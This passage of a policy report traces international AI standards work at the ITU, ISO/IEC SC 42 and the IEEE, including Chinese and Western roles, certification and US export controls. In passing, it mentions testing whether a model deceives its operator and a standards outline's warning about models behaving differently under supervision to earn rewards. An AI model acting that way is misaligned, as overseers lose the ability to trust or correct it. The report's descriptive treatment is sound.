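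F.748.44 sets requirements and evaluation methods for a benchmark for comparing models, according to the summary in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). Two developers might both report that their model answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly, but the figures are hard to compare if one developer chose easier questions or allowed five attempts. F.748.77 is more general. According to ITU's other *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), it describes the workflow of an assessment, the dimensions to assess and a framework for models used in particular fields. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes the standard as covering performance, reliability and security.

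Neither ITU summary mentions dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Testing how well a model answers medical questions and testing whether it will deceive its operator both count as evaluation, but only the deception test provides evidence about losing control of the model. The Recommendations may still be useful for safety if they make developers report results consistently.

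The standard has become the basis for a testing system. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reported from the ITU's July summit in Geneva that CAICT is leading the work to build the system. Its backers call it global public infrastructure for AI evaluation, and the summit launched an international initiative to develop it further.

Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, capable and trustworthy, though this is true only to the extent that developers, buyers or regulators accept the results. Whoever runs a test makes many choices that a standard leaves open, such as which questions to ask and how to score a partly correct answer, so CAICT could have more influence through its role in testing than through its role in drafting.

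Study group 17 has started separate work on a security benchmark for foundation models. It informed study group 21, SC 42 and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) in December 2025, according to ITU's *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025). F.748.77 also has formal links to SC 42 and the IEEE's AI standards committee. These links let a Western expert in SC 42 learn about an ITU draft and comment through the committee, but they don't let that expert join the drafting meetings.

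### Securing AI agents

In study group 17, Question 16 is devoted to AI security. Its description in ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security* includes unintended behaviour as well as misuse and systemic vulnerabilities, so the Question could cover an agent that causes harm without an attacker. ITU (2025) lists the security, trust and identity of agents first among the main topics of the group's December 2025 meeting.

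One project under Question 16 covers security when an AI agent calls on another agent or an outside tool. China Mobile, CAICT and Ant Group support it, according to ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*. Suppose a company's AI agent uses a payment tool to buy a plane ticket. The tool has to check whose agent sent the request and whether that person allowed the purchase. If the first agent passes the job to a second, the tool also has to check whether the permission was passed on. A mistake at any step could let an attacker, or an agent acting in error, spend money without permission.

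The study group plans to finish this text in early 2028, using the slower approval process that gives governments a say as well as companies. China Telecom, China Mobile, CAICT and the phone maker Vivo support a report on methods for evaluating the security of agents, due at the end of 2027, according to ITU's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*. Study group 21 covered agent evaluation earlier in F.748.46, a March 2025 Recommendation on requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large models, listed in AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* (2024).

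Some of the agent work comes from outside China. ITU's *Proposal for a new work item XSTR.ltf-AAI* (2025), from the South Korean research institute ETRI, proposes a survey of trust frameworks. India and its state telecoms research centre support ITU's *Security guidelines for agentic AI-driven IMT 2030 based heterogeneous networks*, which cover networks that agents help to run and are due in late 2028.

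These dates are a problem because developers already connect agents to tools with the Model Context Protocol. By 2028 they will have built a lot of software on it or its successors, and a new ITU framework would have to fit that software, or ITU would have to persuade companies to change it. Study group 17 seems aware of the need to coordinate. After its June 2026 meeting, it sent the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) a summary of its work on agents and asked about the IETF's plans (ITU, *LS update of SG17 on agentic AI*, 2026).

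Chinese and Western companies have a better chance of working together in a new ITU focus group on agent identity and trust. ITU focus groups prepare material for later standards, and companies can take part without joining the ITU. Stokel-Walker reported that the new group's supporters include Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence and technology company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

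The group's tasks include common definitions, credentials for agents, and security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, according to Developing Telecoms' *New ITU focus group aims to make agentic AI trustworthy and accountable*. Continuous assessment matters because an agent's behaviour can change when its developer updates the model or a user connects a new tool, so a year-old certificate may no longer describe the current system. The group reports to study group 17 and scheduled its first meeting for Paris in November 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group to define who controls*.

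The July summit also launched a focus group on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Its leaders are Chinese, and its next meeting is in Hangzhou. Of the two groups, only the one on agents has both Chinese and Western companies named as backers.

### Marking synthetic media

The ITU has so far done more to coordinate work on deepfakes and other synthetic media than to write standards for them. It runs a collaboration with ISO, IEC and other standards organisations on ways to detect deepfakes and verify where a picture or recording came from. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes the two papers that the collaboration released in July 2025, one of them on policy. The papers can help governments find existing standards, but they don't require developers to mark synthetic media.

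A detector examines a video for signs that AI produced it, and has to be updated as generators improve. A provenance system instead attaches a signed record when somebody creates or edits the file, so a viewer can check its history. A missing record doesn't prove that a video is fake, since many cameras don't produce one. Standards are more useful for provenance than for detection, because the camera, the editing software and the website all have to work with the same record.

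In study group 21, Chinese operators are also working on a draft about AI-generated text. In June 2026 China Mobile and China Telecom proposed new content for four of its clauses, according to ITU's *F.AIGC-text* (2026). It isn't clear from the title whether the draft covers labelling or only the quality of the text.

### Which Western companies are left?

Nine of the public records above list sponsors, from the 2024 benchmark proposal to the June 2026 contribution on generated text. Seven of the nine have only Chinese sponsors, and China Telecom is a sponsor of six. ETRI sponsors one of the other two and India sponsors the other. No American or European company sponsors any of the nine. This is too small a selection from a large programme to show the Western share of the ITU's AI work, but it is consistent with the much larger counts for ITU work as a whole.

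Some Western companies still take part. Arnaud Taddei, the chair of study group 17, which handles agent security, works for Broadcom, an American chip and software company. He presented the study group's work at a workshop meant to strengthen its ties with industry (Taddei, 2026, *Industry Engagement Status by ITU-T SG17*). Thales backs the new focus group.

Taddei told the July summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while people in China have planned and organised their participation. As chair, Taddei has an interest in attracting more companies, but the admission is unflattering to the ITU.

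The decline began long before ChatGPT. According to *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021), a study for the Swiss-based DiploFoundation and Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Asian companies became more prominent from the 1990s, and some of the traditional participants reduced their involvement in the main standards organisations. Western companies have also been able to work elsewhere, on mobile networks in 3GPP, a partnership of telecoms standards bodies, and on internet protocols in the IETF. Engineers can settle technical details in both without needing their government's approval to attend.

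The more recent American departures that Sheehan and Feldgoise reported can lead to more, because each one gives other companies less reason to attend. Model developers such as OpenAI had little involvement to begin with. They don't sell telecoms networks, and no large customer is known to be asking them for an ITU certificate.

A company can be visible at the ITU without writing standards there. At the July summit, for example, the ITU launched a commission to widen access to AI. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE are members, but the commission can't make rules. Stokel-Walker reported that Chinese companies and institutions were prominent in the standards programme, one floor below the main stage.

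Western engineers can still take part in ITU work. According to ITU's June meeting summary, several of study group 17's Questions scheduled a working week in Chongqing for September 2026, with remote access, and one scheduled a session on trust and agents in New York a week later. An American engineer could have joined both, though the Chongqing meetings would have run largely at night in the United States.

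### The dispute over facial recognition

The best-known dispute over Chinese AI proposals in the ITU began in 2019, when the Financial Times obtained leaked documents. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* relayed the newspaper's report that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance.

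Part of the worry was that developing countries, according to the South China Morning Post, are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy. A standard for a surveillance system lists what the system should be able to do, and a city with few technical staff can copy that list into a tender. If the list includes matching faces against a database, every bidder has to offer it, and a company that helped write the list has a product ready.

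Teleanu found that critics also objected on political grounds, fearing that Chinese companies would misuse standards to promote technologies that threaten democratic values and human rights. A standard from a UN agency may make an intrusive system look like normal equipment, even though it doesn't authorise surveillance and national law can forbid what it describes. Many of the people such a system would film aren't represented in the study groups.

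Teleanu considers the concern about Chinese aims legitimate, but argues that China can succeed only if other participants don't oppose it enough. The study draws on interviews with 27 experts. Teleanu tried but failed to interview Chinese participants in standards work, so the study doesn't include the companies' own reasons. The companies might have said that cities were already buying such cameras and needed common formats.

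Two years after the leak, Teleanu still called the facial recognition text a proposal, which suggests that the ITU hadn't adopted it by the end of 2021. It is less clear what happened to the texts on video monitoring. The dispute showed that a draft can attract opposition once outsiders know what is in it. The ITU still keeps most drafts closed, so outsiders may again need a leak to learn about a draft they would oppose.

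### What the 2026 conference decided

Governments reopened Resolution 214, the ITU's basic text on AI, at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. The conference is the ITU's highest authority and meets every four years. The United States, Canada and European governments helped propose the resolution in 2022.

This time the United States wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecoms standards consultant, described the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. It is one of a series of American addenda posted in late October in ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). Rutkowski calls the five other proposals modest. They came from African, European and Arab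 groups of countries, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Vietnam.

A ban of this kind could have caused years of argument about where governance begins. A framework for agents' credentials looks like engineering, but a benchmark for judging whether a model is trustworthy might count as engineering or governance.

The conference ended on 27 November with AI standards for security and interoperability among its priorities, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The work on agents can therefore continue. This doesn't show what happened to the American wording on ethics and regulation, since a government could support security standards and still oppose the rest. The ITU has restricted the provisional text of the conference's decisions to authorised users.

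### Company groups and individual groups in the IEEE

IEEE working groups avoid this kind of diplomacy because governments don't approve their texts. A company's experience in a working group depends mainly on whether the group's members are entities or individuals.

In an entity group, the company pays for membership and appoints a representative. The representative may have to check a disputed clause with a manager or a lawyer before agreeing to it. This is slow, but the other members learn what the company itself will accept. A few interested companies can start such a group, so a company with a product and a few partners can move quickly.

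Professors and independent consultants can more easily join a working group whose members are individuals. Engineers there argue in their own names, and someone with no employer can get a clause adopted with a good argument, although a company can still send several people.

A published standard from an entity group lists the member organisations, while one from an individual group generally lists people without their employers. It is therefore easier to find out which companies wrote a data-sharing standard than which ones helped write an ethics standard.

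### Standards that Chinese companies led

WeBank, a Chinese online bank whose largest shareholder is Tencent, led work on the IEEE's guide to federated machine learning, IEEE 3652.1, approved in 2020. Qiang Yang, then WeBank's chief AI officer, chaired the working group. Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without handing each other their data.

In the simplest version, a server sends the same model to three banks. Each bank trains it on its own customers' records and returns only the changes to the model. The server averages the changes, sends out the improved model and repeats the process. If a bank and a shop hold different data about the same customers, they need a more complicated method, which first matches the customers without revealing the rest of the records. The changes can leak information about the records, so participants may need to encrypt them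 or add random noise.

The guide defines these types of federated learning and explains when each is suitable, how to evaluate performance, and how to meet legal requirements. Intel reportedly took part alongside Chinese companies, which would make the guide an example of American and Chinese companies working together on AI and privacy.

Ant Group led the development of a related standard, IEEE 2830, published in 2021. It covers machine learning in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the rest of the computer can't read. Several companies can send encrypted data there, train a model on it and get the result without seeing each other's records.

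Companies have a commercial reason to agree on these subjects, since two banks can't train a model together if their federated learning systems are incompatible. But both standards are about handling data, and neither covers how to stop an AI system.

P3419, on evaluating large language models, is closer to safety. The "P" means the IEEE has authorised the project. P3419 belongs to the AI standards committee, but the committee's roster doesn't show who is drafting it, because a working group's members can be quite different from its parent committee's.

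P3419 also overlaps with the ITU's benchmark and SC 42's planned series on testing. Teleanu warns that some participants look for the most favourable forum, which can leave several organisations doing the same work. With three documents on evaluation, a developer could choose the one on which its model does best. But competition could help if the drafters of one text found a better method and the others copied it.

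### The 7000 series on ethics

The IEEE's 7000 series came out of a programme on ethics in autonomous systems that began in 2016, and individuals rather than companies wrote its main standards. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process in which engineers identify the people a system will affect, find out what those people value, turn the values into requirements, and trace each requirement through the design. For a care robot, respect for privacy might become a testable rule that the camera switches off in the bathroom.

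IEEE 7001, on transparency, is more specific. It describes levels of transparency for different groups, because an elderly user needs a simple explanation of what a robot is doing, while an accident investigator needs a detailed log. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, chaired the working group. IEEE 7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, is closest in subject to ISO/IEC TS 8200, because it concerns what a system does when something goes wrong.

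Academics and consultants, many of them European, led the best-known projects, and no Chinese company is known to have led one. Chinese engineers may have joined as individuals, but a name listed without an employer is poor evidence that a company took part. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000, part of the series, as a joint standard in 2022. National bodies, including China's, could consider the text during that adoption, but only after the IEEE had settled most of it.

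### Do they argue over the same safety text?

The best evidence of Chinese and Western engineers arguing over the same safety text comes from SC 42. The wording of its Chinese-edited specification on controllability changed before publication, and both Alibaba Cloud and the large American companies have people involved in the committee's work. But SC 42's comments are closed, so the public can't tell whether a Microsoft engineer disputed a clause with a Huawei engineer or two professors did most of the work.

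The same companies rarely meet in the ITU. Chinese operators propose texts on agent security in a group chaired by a Broadcom employee, but the chair runs the discussion and doesn't represent a model developer. None of the published sponsors of the testing and agent projects would defend the practice of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic against a Chinese draft. South Korea and India provide some competition, so these aren't purely Chinese discussions.

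The IEEE would be well suited to debate between Chinese and Western AI companies, because they can join the same working group under their own names without going through a government. Intel's reported participation in the federated learning guide suggests that this can work for privacy. The IEEE's work on control and ethics has mostly involved Western individuals, and there is no public evidence yet that Chinese and Western model developers have disputed the same clause in P3419.

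The ITU's focus group on agents could quickly change the ITU's position. If Huawei and Thales jointly draft criteria for deciding when an agent can be trusted, they will be debating a safety question on which SC 42 had little more than plans in 2025. However, Thales doesn't build a leading language model, and the companies that do would still have to take part.

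## Do companies and governments use the agreed standards?

Governments and companies use some of SC 42's texts, but often change them first. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, word for word. China built a scored assessment around the process in the same document. Anthropic and Amazon have certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Alibaba Cloud engineers who contribute to SC 42's guidance on generative AI risks expect China to need a different text.

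### The guidance on generative AI risks

The guidance, ISO/IEC TS 25568, began as a Chinese proposal. SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a form dated 8 April, nominated Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. A planning group in working group 3 then worked on an outline. When the proposal went to a ballot in October, ISO/IEC's ballot form (2024) named SC 42 as the proposer and an ANSI employee as the contact, but Qing An was still the nominee for project leader.

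The ballot closed on 22 January 2025, and the project started three weeks later, according to DIN, the German standards body. The committee draft was due by August 2025 and publication in January 2027. ISO/IEC's project record shows that the committee draft went out on 8 May 2026, more than eight months late. ISO's catalogue still listed the project at that stage in June, and there is no public record of a later one. An eight-week ballot is still needed, so the January date will be hard to meet.

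In November 2026 China's market regulator said China had developed the guidance with "multiple countries", according to Xinhua. The title in Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026) matches that of TS 25568, but neither version of the report names the countries. A new project needs experts from at least five participating members, so at least four countries besides China probably promised to help. Germany's DIN has assigned the project to its own committee on trustworthy AI, and Britain's BSI invites comments on it. Both countries therefore follow the work, but their experts may not have written any of it.

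The regulator called the guidance the first international proposal on governing generative AI, which is true only if "governing" has a narrow meaning. SC 42 was already adding generative AI to its terminology when China made the proposal, and China Telecom had proposed the ITU's benchmark for foundation models a week earlier.

The scope has three parts: what an organisation should aim for when it looks for risks, where the risks come from and who faces them, and how to analyse and treat them. After two years of international work, the wording in ISO's catalogue in June 2026 was still the same as in SAC's form of April 2024, so China's national body decided what the document would cover. The same can't be said of the content within that scope, because most of it hadn't been written when the countries voted.

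The outline that ISO circulated with the ballot for this Chinese-led project lists eight objectives, some of which cover risks that SC 42's published documents hardly mention. Under "human autonomy", it warns of models that behave differently under supervision to earn higher rewards. It names reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, as a new source of this risk. Another objective covers catastrophic threats, including easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

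The outline also assigns risks to the companies involved at each stage of a system's life. Data providers and model developers deal with risks in training, for example, while the company that provides the finished system deals with harmful output. According to the outline, malicious users are hard to manage at the model level, so the companies that run platforms and services have to manage them, and no single party should carry all the responsibility.

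Wording that gives more responsibility to service providers could matter a lot commercially. It would suit a developer that lets anyone download its model, as Alibaba does with Qwen, because the developer can't watch what people do with the copies. But Alibaba also runs cloud services, so the same wording would give it some duties while relieving it of others. Giving service providers more responsibility is also reasonable because they are generally the ones who can stop a malicious user.

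The outline has much less detail on what to do about the risks. The sections on assessing consequences and likelihood have headings but no text, as do the chapters on treatment and controls. The countries that voted for the project had agreed that a company should worry about a deceptive model, but they had not agreed on how to test for one or when to withhold it from release.

### A different text for China

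China's mirror committee discussed the subject during its Standards Week on 24–26 December 2025, which more than 400 people attended. According to SESEC, Alibaba Cloud's proposal for a national standard dominated the session on trustworthy AI, and the aim was to keep the national and international timetables aligned.

This proposal would borrow the framework of TS 25568 but change too much to count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish it first. SESEC doesn't report which international provisions the Alibaba Cloud expert thought unsuitable for China.

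China's existing rules suggest that companies operating there will probably face requirements that international standards don't cover. An earlier Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are recognised in other countries too. Others are about how a model should answer questions on China's political system and history. An international committee is very unlikely to agree on those answers, but a company that offers a chatbot in China can't ignore them.

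The outline of TS 25568 shows how a text can get around such differences. It calls for generated content to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws". Delegates from Beijing and Berlin could both accept this because each would apply it to their own society. The committee draft isn't public and may not include the phrase. If it does, two companies could follow the same guidance and train their models to give opposite answers.

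The agreement in SC 42 therefore looks real but limited. Chinese and Western experts can use the same list of risks, stages of a system's life and names for the companies involved, but they haven't shown that they agree on the measures. However, the Alibaba Cloud expert spoke five months before the committee draft, and the final text may suit China better than the version the expert had seen.

If China published its standard first, Chinese companies would start to build their procedures around it, and their experts would then have a reason to resist anything different in SC 42. Alternatively, early use in China could show which measures work, and An's team could bring that experience to the committee.

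Britain may adopt the guidance more faithfully than China. BSI lists TS 25568 as a planned British document with the same number and title, which suggests that it will republish the text unchanged. Republishing takes BSI little work, and it won't show whether any British company follows the guidance.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for how an organisation sets up, uses and keeps improving the policies, responsibilities and records for managing its AI. A company can therefore pass or fail an audit against it.

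Suppose a bank wants a certificate that covers its customer service chatbot. The auditor asks who is responsible for the chatbot, how the bank assessed its risks and its effects on customers, and which safeguards it chose. The auditor then looks for evidence that staff follow the procedures. If the policy requires a manager to approve every update, the bank should have a record of each approval. If customers complained about wrong answers, the bank should show how it responded.

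The auditor doesn't have to question the chatbot to measure its error rate. The standard sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list things a model must refuse to do. The certificate is evidence that a bank chose its acceptable error rate in an orderly way. The bank could accept one wrong answer in 50, record its reasons and keep its certificate, while a competitor with the same certificate allows one in 5,000.

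According to the ballot form for TS 25568, another limit is that ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for risks in designing and operating AI systems, but none specific to generative AI. The people proposing TS 25568 had to show a gap in the existing documents, so they had a reason to stress this. A company can still apply the general controls to a language model, but it has to work out for itself what they mean for invented facts or for instructions hidden in a web page.

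A company also chooses what its certificate covers. Amazon's cloud business announced in 2024 that its certificate covered four named AI services, including Bedrock, which offers language models from several developers. Customers therefore have to check that the certificate covers the service they are buying.

Roberts and Ziosi say there is no public dataset of which companies have adopted which standards, so any list of certificate holders has to rely on what companies announce. They cite Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and the Indian IT services company Infosys as examples of companies using ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. None of the three is Chinese, but Roberts and Ziosi, who are based in Britain, chose them only as examples, so they aren't evidence that Chinese companies lack certificates.

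Whether a company takes part in SC 42 is a poor guide to whether it uses the committee's standards. Anthropic is certified to a standard that it apparently didn't help to write, since no public record shows the company taking part in SC 42. Companies such as Huawei have spent years in the committee, but membership doesn't commit them to using its standards.

According to SESEC, China has used ISO/IEC 42001 more loosely. In January 2025, China's mirror committee drew on the frameworks in ISO/IEC 42001 to publish an industry standard for assessing how mature a company's use of AI is. In October 2025, Chinese companies including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud began turning the industry standard into a national one, which will grade a company's AI strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency.

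ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help a company manage AI responsibly, while the Chinese model is meant to help companies adopt AI, find their weaknesses and carry out the government's policy of spreading AI through industry. A factory could get a good grade under the Chinese model partly because its AI saves money. A high grade therefore wouldn't mean the same thing as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even if the two documents use similar headings.

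The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed worried that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after an auditor issued it, because developers keep changing their models. Some thought it made more sense to certify the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. This avoids the timing problem, but it doesn't certify the model itself, which is what customers mostly worry about.

### China's graded version of the risk guidance

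China's GB/T 46347, published in October 2025, sets out an assessment of AI risk management, the subject of ISO/IEC 23894. The comparison below relies mainly on SESEC's account of the Chinese standard.

| | ISO/IEC 23894 | GB/T 46347 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps an organisation manage AI risks | Measures how well an organisation manages them |
| Process | Communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review | The same steps, plus planning, as six areas of ability |
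| Result | No grade | A grade based on a numerical score, from "initial" to "optimisation" |
| Social and ethical risks | Includes provisions on harmful bias | Treats discrimination, biased data, privacy violations, deepfakes and "information cocoons" as core risks |
| Main sources | ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management | China's edition of ISO 31000, a Chinese AI safety framework, and ISO/IEC 23894 |

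An information cocoon forms when a recommendation system shows people only what they already like or believe. The safety framework comes from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a different body from SC 42's mirror committee.

The last row of the table makes it harder to credit SC 42 with bringing China and the West together on risk. Much of what the two documents share comes from ISO 31000, a general risk standard that China had already adopted unchanged. ISO/IEC 23894 applied it to AI, but Chinese and European risk managers would have had a good deal of common language without SC 42.

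The shared process could still save companies work. For example, a German company that sells software for spotting defects in car parts and has followed ISO/IEC 23894 would already have a list of risks, a person responsible for each, and records of how it monitors them. It could show these to a Chinese assessor, but it would have to do extra work on the Chinese scoring system and on risks such as deepfakes, which have little to do with car parts.

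SESEC, a project whose job includes promoting European and international standards in China, expects significant overlap between the Chinese standard and the work European companies do to comply with the EU's AI Act. It bases this on a comparison of the texts. It doesn't report any company that has reused its AI Act documents for the Chinese standard, or estimate how much money a company might save by doing so.

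CESI plans to run trial assessments under GB/T 46347 in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC considers such trials a familiar way for voluntary Chinese standards to become, in practice, a condition for selling in China. SC 42's guidance sets no requirements, but it could then affect companies through a Chinese standard that does.

### Why the EU is writing some of its own

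Europe adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changing the text. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, published it in February 2024 as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*. National standards bodies across Europe have to republish it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but companies don't have to follow it.

Adopting the text doesn't make it one of the designated standards that carry legal weight under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are responsible for preparing those, and Roberts and Ziosi report that the two bodies will take some directly from ISO and IEC. In other areas, experts judged the international texts inadequate for the Act, so Europe is writing its own.

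One reason is that the two systems define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Under the ISO approach, a company that sells software for sorting job applications might, for example, treat unfair rejections as a risk to its reputation and accept a small number of them. It should also consider the effects on applicants, but it decides how much weight to give them. Under the AI Act, the harm to an applicant counts even if nobody finds out and the company loses nothing. A standard meant to show compliance with the Act therefore can't let the company decide how much that harm matters.

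The Act also regulates products, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are about organisations. A well-run company can still sell a bad product, so a regulator who wants to know whether a medical device is safe needs evidence about the device itself.

The EU's decision limits what Chinese and Western experts can settle together in SC 42. China has a vote there but none in CEN or CENELEC, whose members are European and whose standards would carry the most legal weight in Europe. A Chinese company with a European subsidiary could still try to join through a national committee, but China's national body couldn't vote on the result.

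Companies outside Europe may adopt the European standards if they find it cheaper to follow one demanding set of rules everywhere. Roberts and Ziosi consider it very uncertain whether this will happen with AI. If it did, companies would have a common standard, but China and the West would not have negotiated it.

Terminology standards have had more success, and Europe is also taking up SC 42's amendment on generative AI terms. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft of that amendment, defines "generative AI" and "AI model", and the outline of TS 25568 takes its terms from the same amendment. Common terms are easier to agree on than common limits because Europe can accept a definition without giving up its own rules.

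### Does it change what companies do?

The best argument for shared texts concerns the information that passes between companies. The head of a research centre on cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai made this argument in November 2026, in a commentary defending TS 25568 in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The commentary described an AI product's path to its users, in which each party knows things the others don't. The model's developer knows how it did in tests and where it fails, the company that builds an app knows how the model fits into the product, and the customer knows how people use it.

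If all three recorded model versions, known limits and serious incidents in a similar way, customers could compare products before buying and would know when an update required a new test. A company that sells in several countries could reuse its records, and a small one that can't afford its own test team could rely on its supplier's. Common formats for recording where a video came from would help websites check each other's material, but, as the author points out, they can't prove that a video's claims are true.

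The author is promoting a Chinese initiative in a Chinese state newspaper, but acknowledges that the proposal is unfinished and that its use depends on whether the drafting stays open, the methods work in different settings and organisations can afford them. The benefits the author describes are predictions about a document whose chapters on controls were empty when SC 42 voted on it.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that adoption of international AI standards was low, and treated ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. They partly blamed competing documents from faster organisations that developers prefer, and some felt overwhelmed by the choice. Having many documents to choose from also lets a company pick the least demanding one or use none at all.

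AI companies face less pressure from customers to adopt standards than companies in some other industries do. Where a few large retailers dominate a market, they can require every supplier to get a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this works less well for AI because the buyers are spread over many sectors, while a few companies supply the most advanced models. A hospital or a law firm has little power to make OpenAI change how it tests a model.

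Even standards with more official backing may not change much. China has a final national standard on the safety of generative AI services, with detailed good practice on personal information and copyright in training data. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. If a standard written for Chinese regulators is that hard to enforce, SC 42 guidance alone is unlikely to slow companies down.

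The evidence that the standards have created a common vocabulary is stronger than the evidence that they have improved conduct. China's risk standard follows the same process as Europe's, and its generative AI proposal uses the international framework. Nobody has published a comparison of how companies behaved before and after they adopted one of these texts. Such a comparison would be hard to make, since companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful than others.

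Guidance can also become more influential over time. According to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), companies used to pay little attention to China's own guidance documents because they weren't binding. In 2026 the Standardization Administration of China prominently launched two of them, one on grading "smart" devices and the other on how AI agents connect to each other. SESEC thinks such documents increasingly lead to formal standards and may eventually support conditions for entering the Chinese market.

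The agent series covers identity, discovery and the use of outside tools, so it overlaps with protocols that American companies developed and with the ITU's unfinished work. Experts told the mirror committee in December 2025 that the series could become a voluntary national standard after trials, or a compulsory one if necessary. If a Western company waits for SC 42 or the ITU to finish an international standard, its Chinese customers may already be following a national one by then.

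## Do sanctions and government policy let the companies work together?

American companies can write AI standards with Huawei and other companies on the Entity List without an export licence, as long as the standard is intended for publication and they don't share sensitive technology. This broad permission dates only from July 2024. For the five years before that, the rules were narrower and harder to interpret, and some American companies stopped sharing information in international committees. The governments involved all want their companies in the committees, though Washington and Beijing each hope to gain influence there at the other's expense.

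### What changed in May 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needed a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal.

The listing restricted what other people could tell Huawei. It didn't remove Huawei from any committee, and the United States couldn't have done so through export law. Under the export rules, "technology" includes information, and a company can release it by talking to a foreigner or writing an email. An American engineer who explained an unpublished design to a Huawei delegate could therefore break the law. Public information was exempt, but working groups mostly discuss drafts that the public can't see.

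Six days after the listing, BIS issued a temporary licence that let companies deal with Huawei where necessary to develop 5G standards. It removed that permission in August, saying the existing rules were enough. BIS's *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019), published the same month, showed how little those rules allowed. Companies needed a licence for activities such as taking part in a non-public working group, exchanging emails within a standards body or putting documents on a closed website, if the activity disclosed controlled, unpublished technology and a listed company was involved.

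SC 42 works in much this way, with closed drafting sessions and documents behind a login. Experts could still discuss what "human oversight" means, because a definition doesn't usually reveal how to build or use a product. An engineer who illustrated the point with the company's unreleased monitoring software would have taken a greater legal risk. Engineers would find that line hard to draw during a meeting, so a cautious company might have told them to say nothing.

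### The IEEE's restrictions on Huawei staff

The IEEE reacted before BIS had explained any of this. As a New York corporation, it has to obey American export law everywhere it operates, and violations can lead to large fines or prison. It issued guidance on 22 May 2019 and answers to common questions two days later. Under those answers, an employee of a listed company could keep the title of editor or peer reviewer but couldn't review a paper before the IEEE had accepted it, when a review could still affect the decision. The IEEE could pay for the employee's travel to a meeting but couldn't give the employee a souvenir made in the United States.

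The restrictions affected standards work less than they affected publishing. Huawei's engineers could still join technical groups whose meetings were open to anyone interested, but they could not take part in closed technical discussions. If a meeting covered both technical and other business, the chair could exclude them from the whole meeting.

The answers also dealt with subsidiaries, which matters for Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. BIS had listed only Huawei's foreign affiliates, so Futurewei was not on the list. The IEEE let employees of an unlisted subsidiary participate without restrictions in groups whose members are individuals, but it applied the restrictions in groups whose members are companies, because the parent could tell the subsidiary how to vote.

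Chinese scientists objected strongly to the peer review rule (South China Morning Post, 2019). The IEEE asked the US government what the law required, and on 2 June let Huawei staff edit and review again. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) told members that the organisation had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from legal risk, and acknowledged that many of them had been worried. The government's answer gave the IEEE legal grounds for the reversal, but it isn't clear whether the IEEE would have asked so quickly without the backlash.

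The bar had lasted 11 days. The IEEE had imposed it based on its own reading of the law, without an order from the US government. The new guidance from the IEEE (2019) did not cover private technical conversations with Huawei staff and advised members to ask a lawyer about those.

### Three rules for standards work

BIS loosened the restrictions in three steps. In the table, "low-level" means technology that is either not on the Commerce Control List (the government's list of sensitive items) or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.

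| Rule | Who may receive it | What a company may release | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 foreign affiliates | Low-level technology | To develop or revise a voluntary standard in a recognised type of standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Companies listed under the Entity List's main provision | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography | To develop, adopt or apply a voluntary standard intended for publication |
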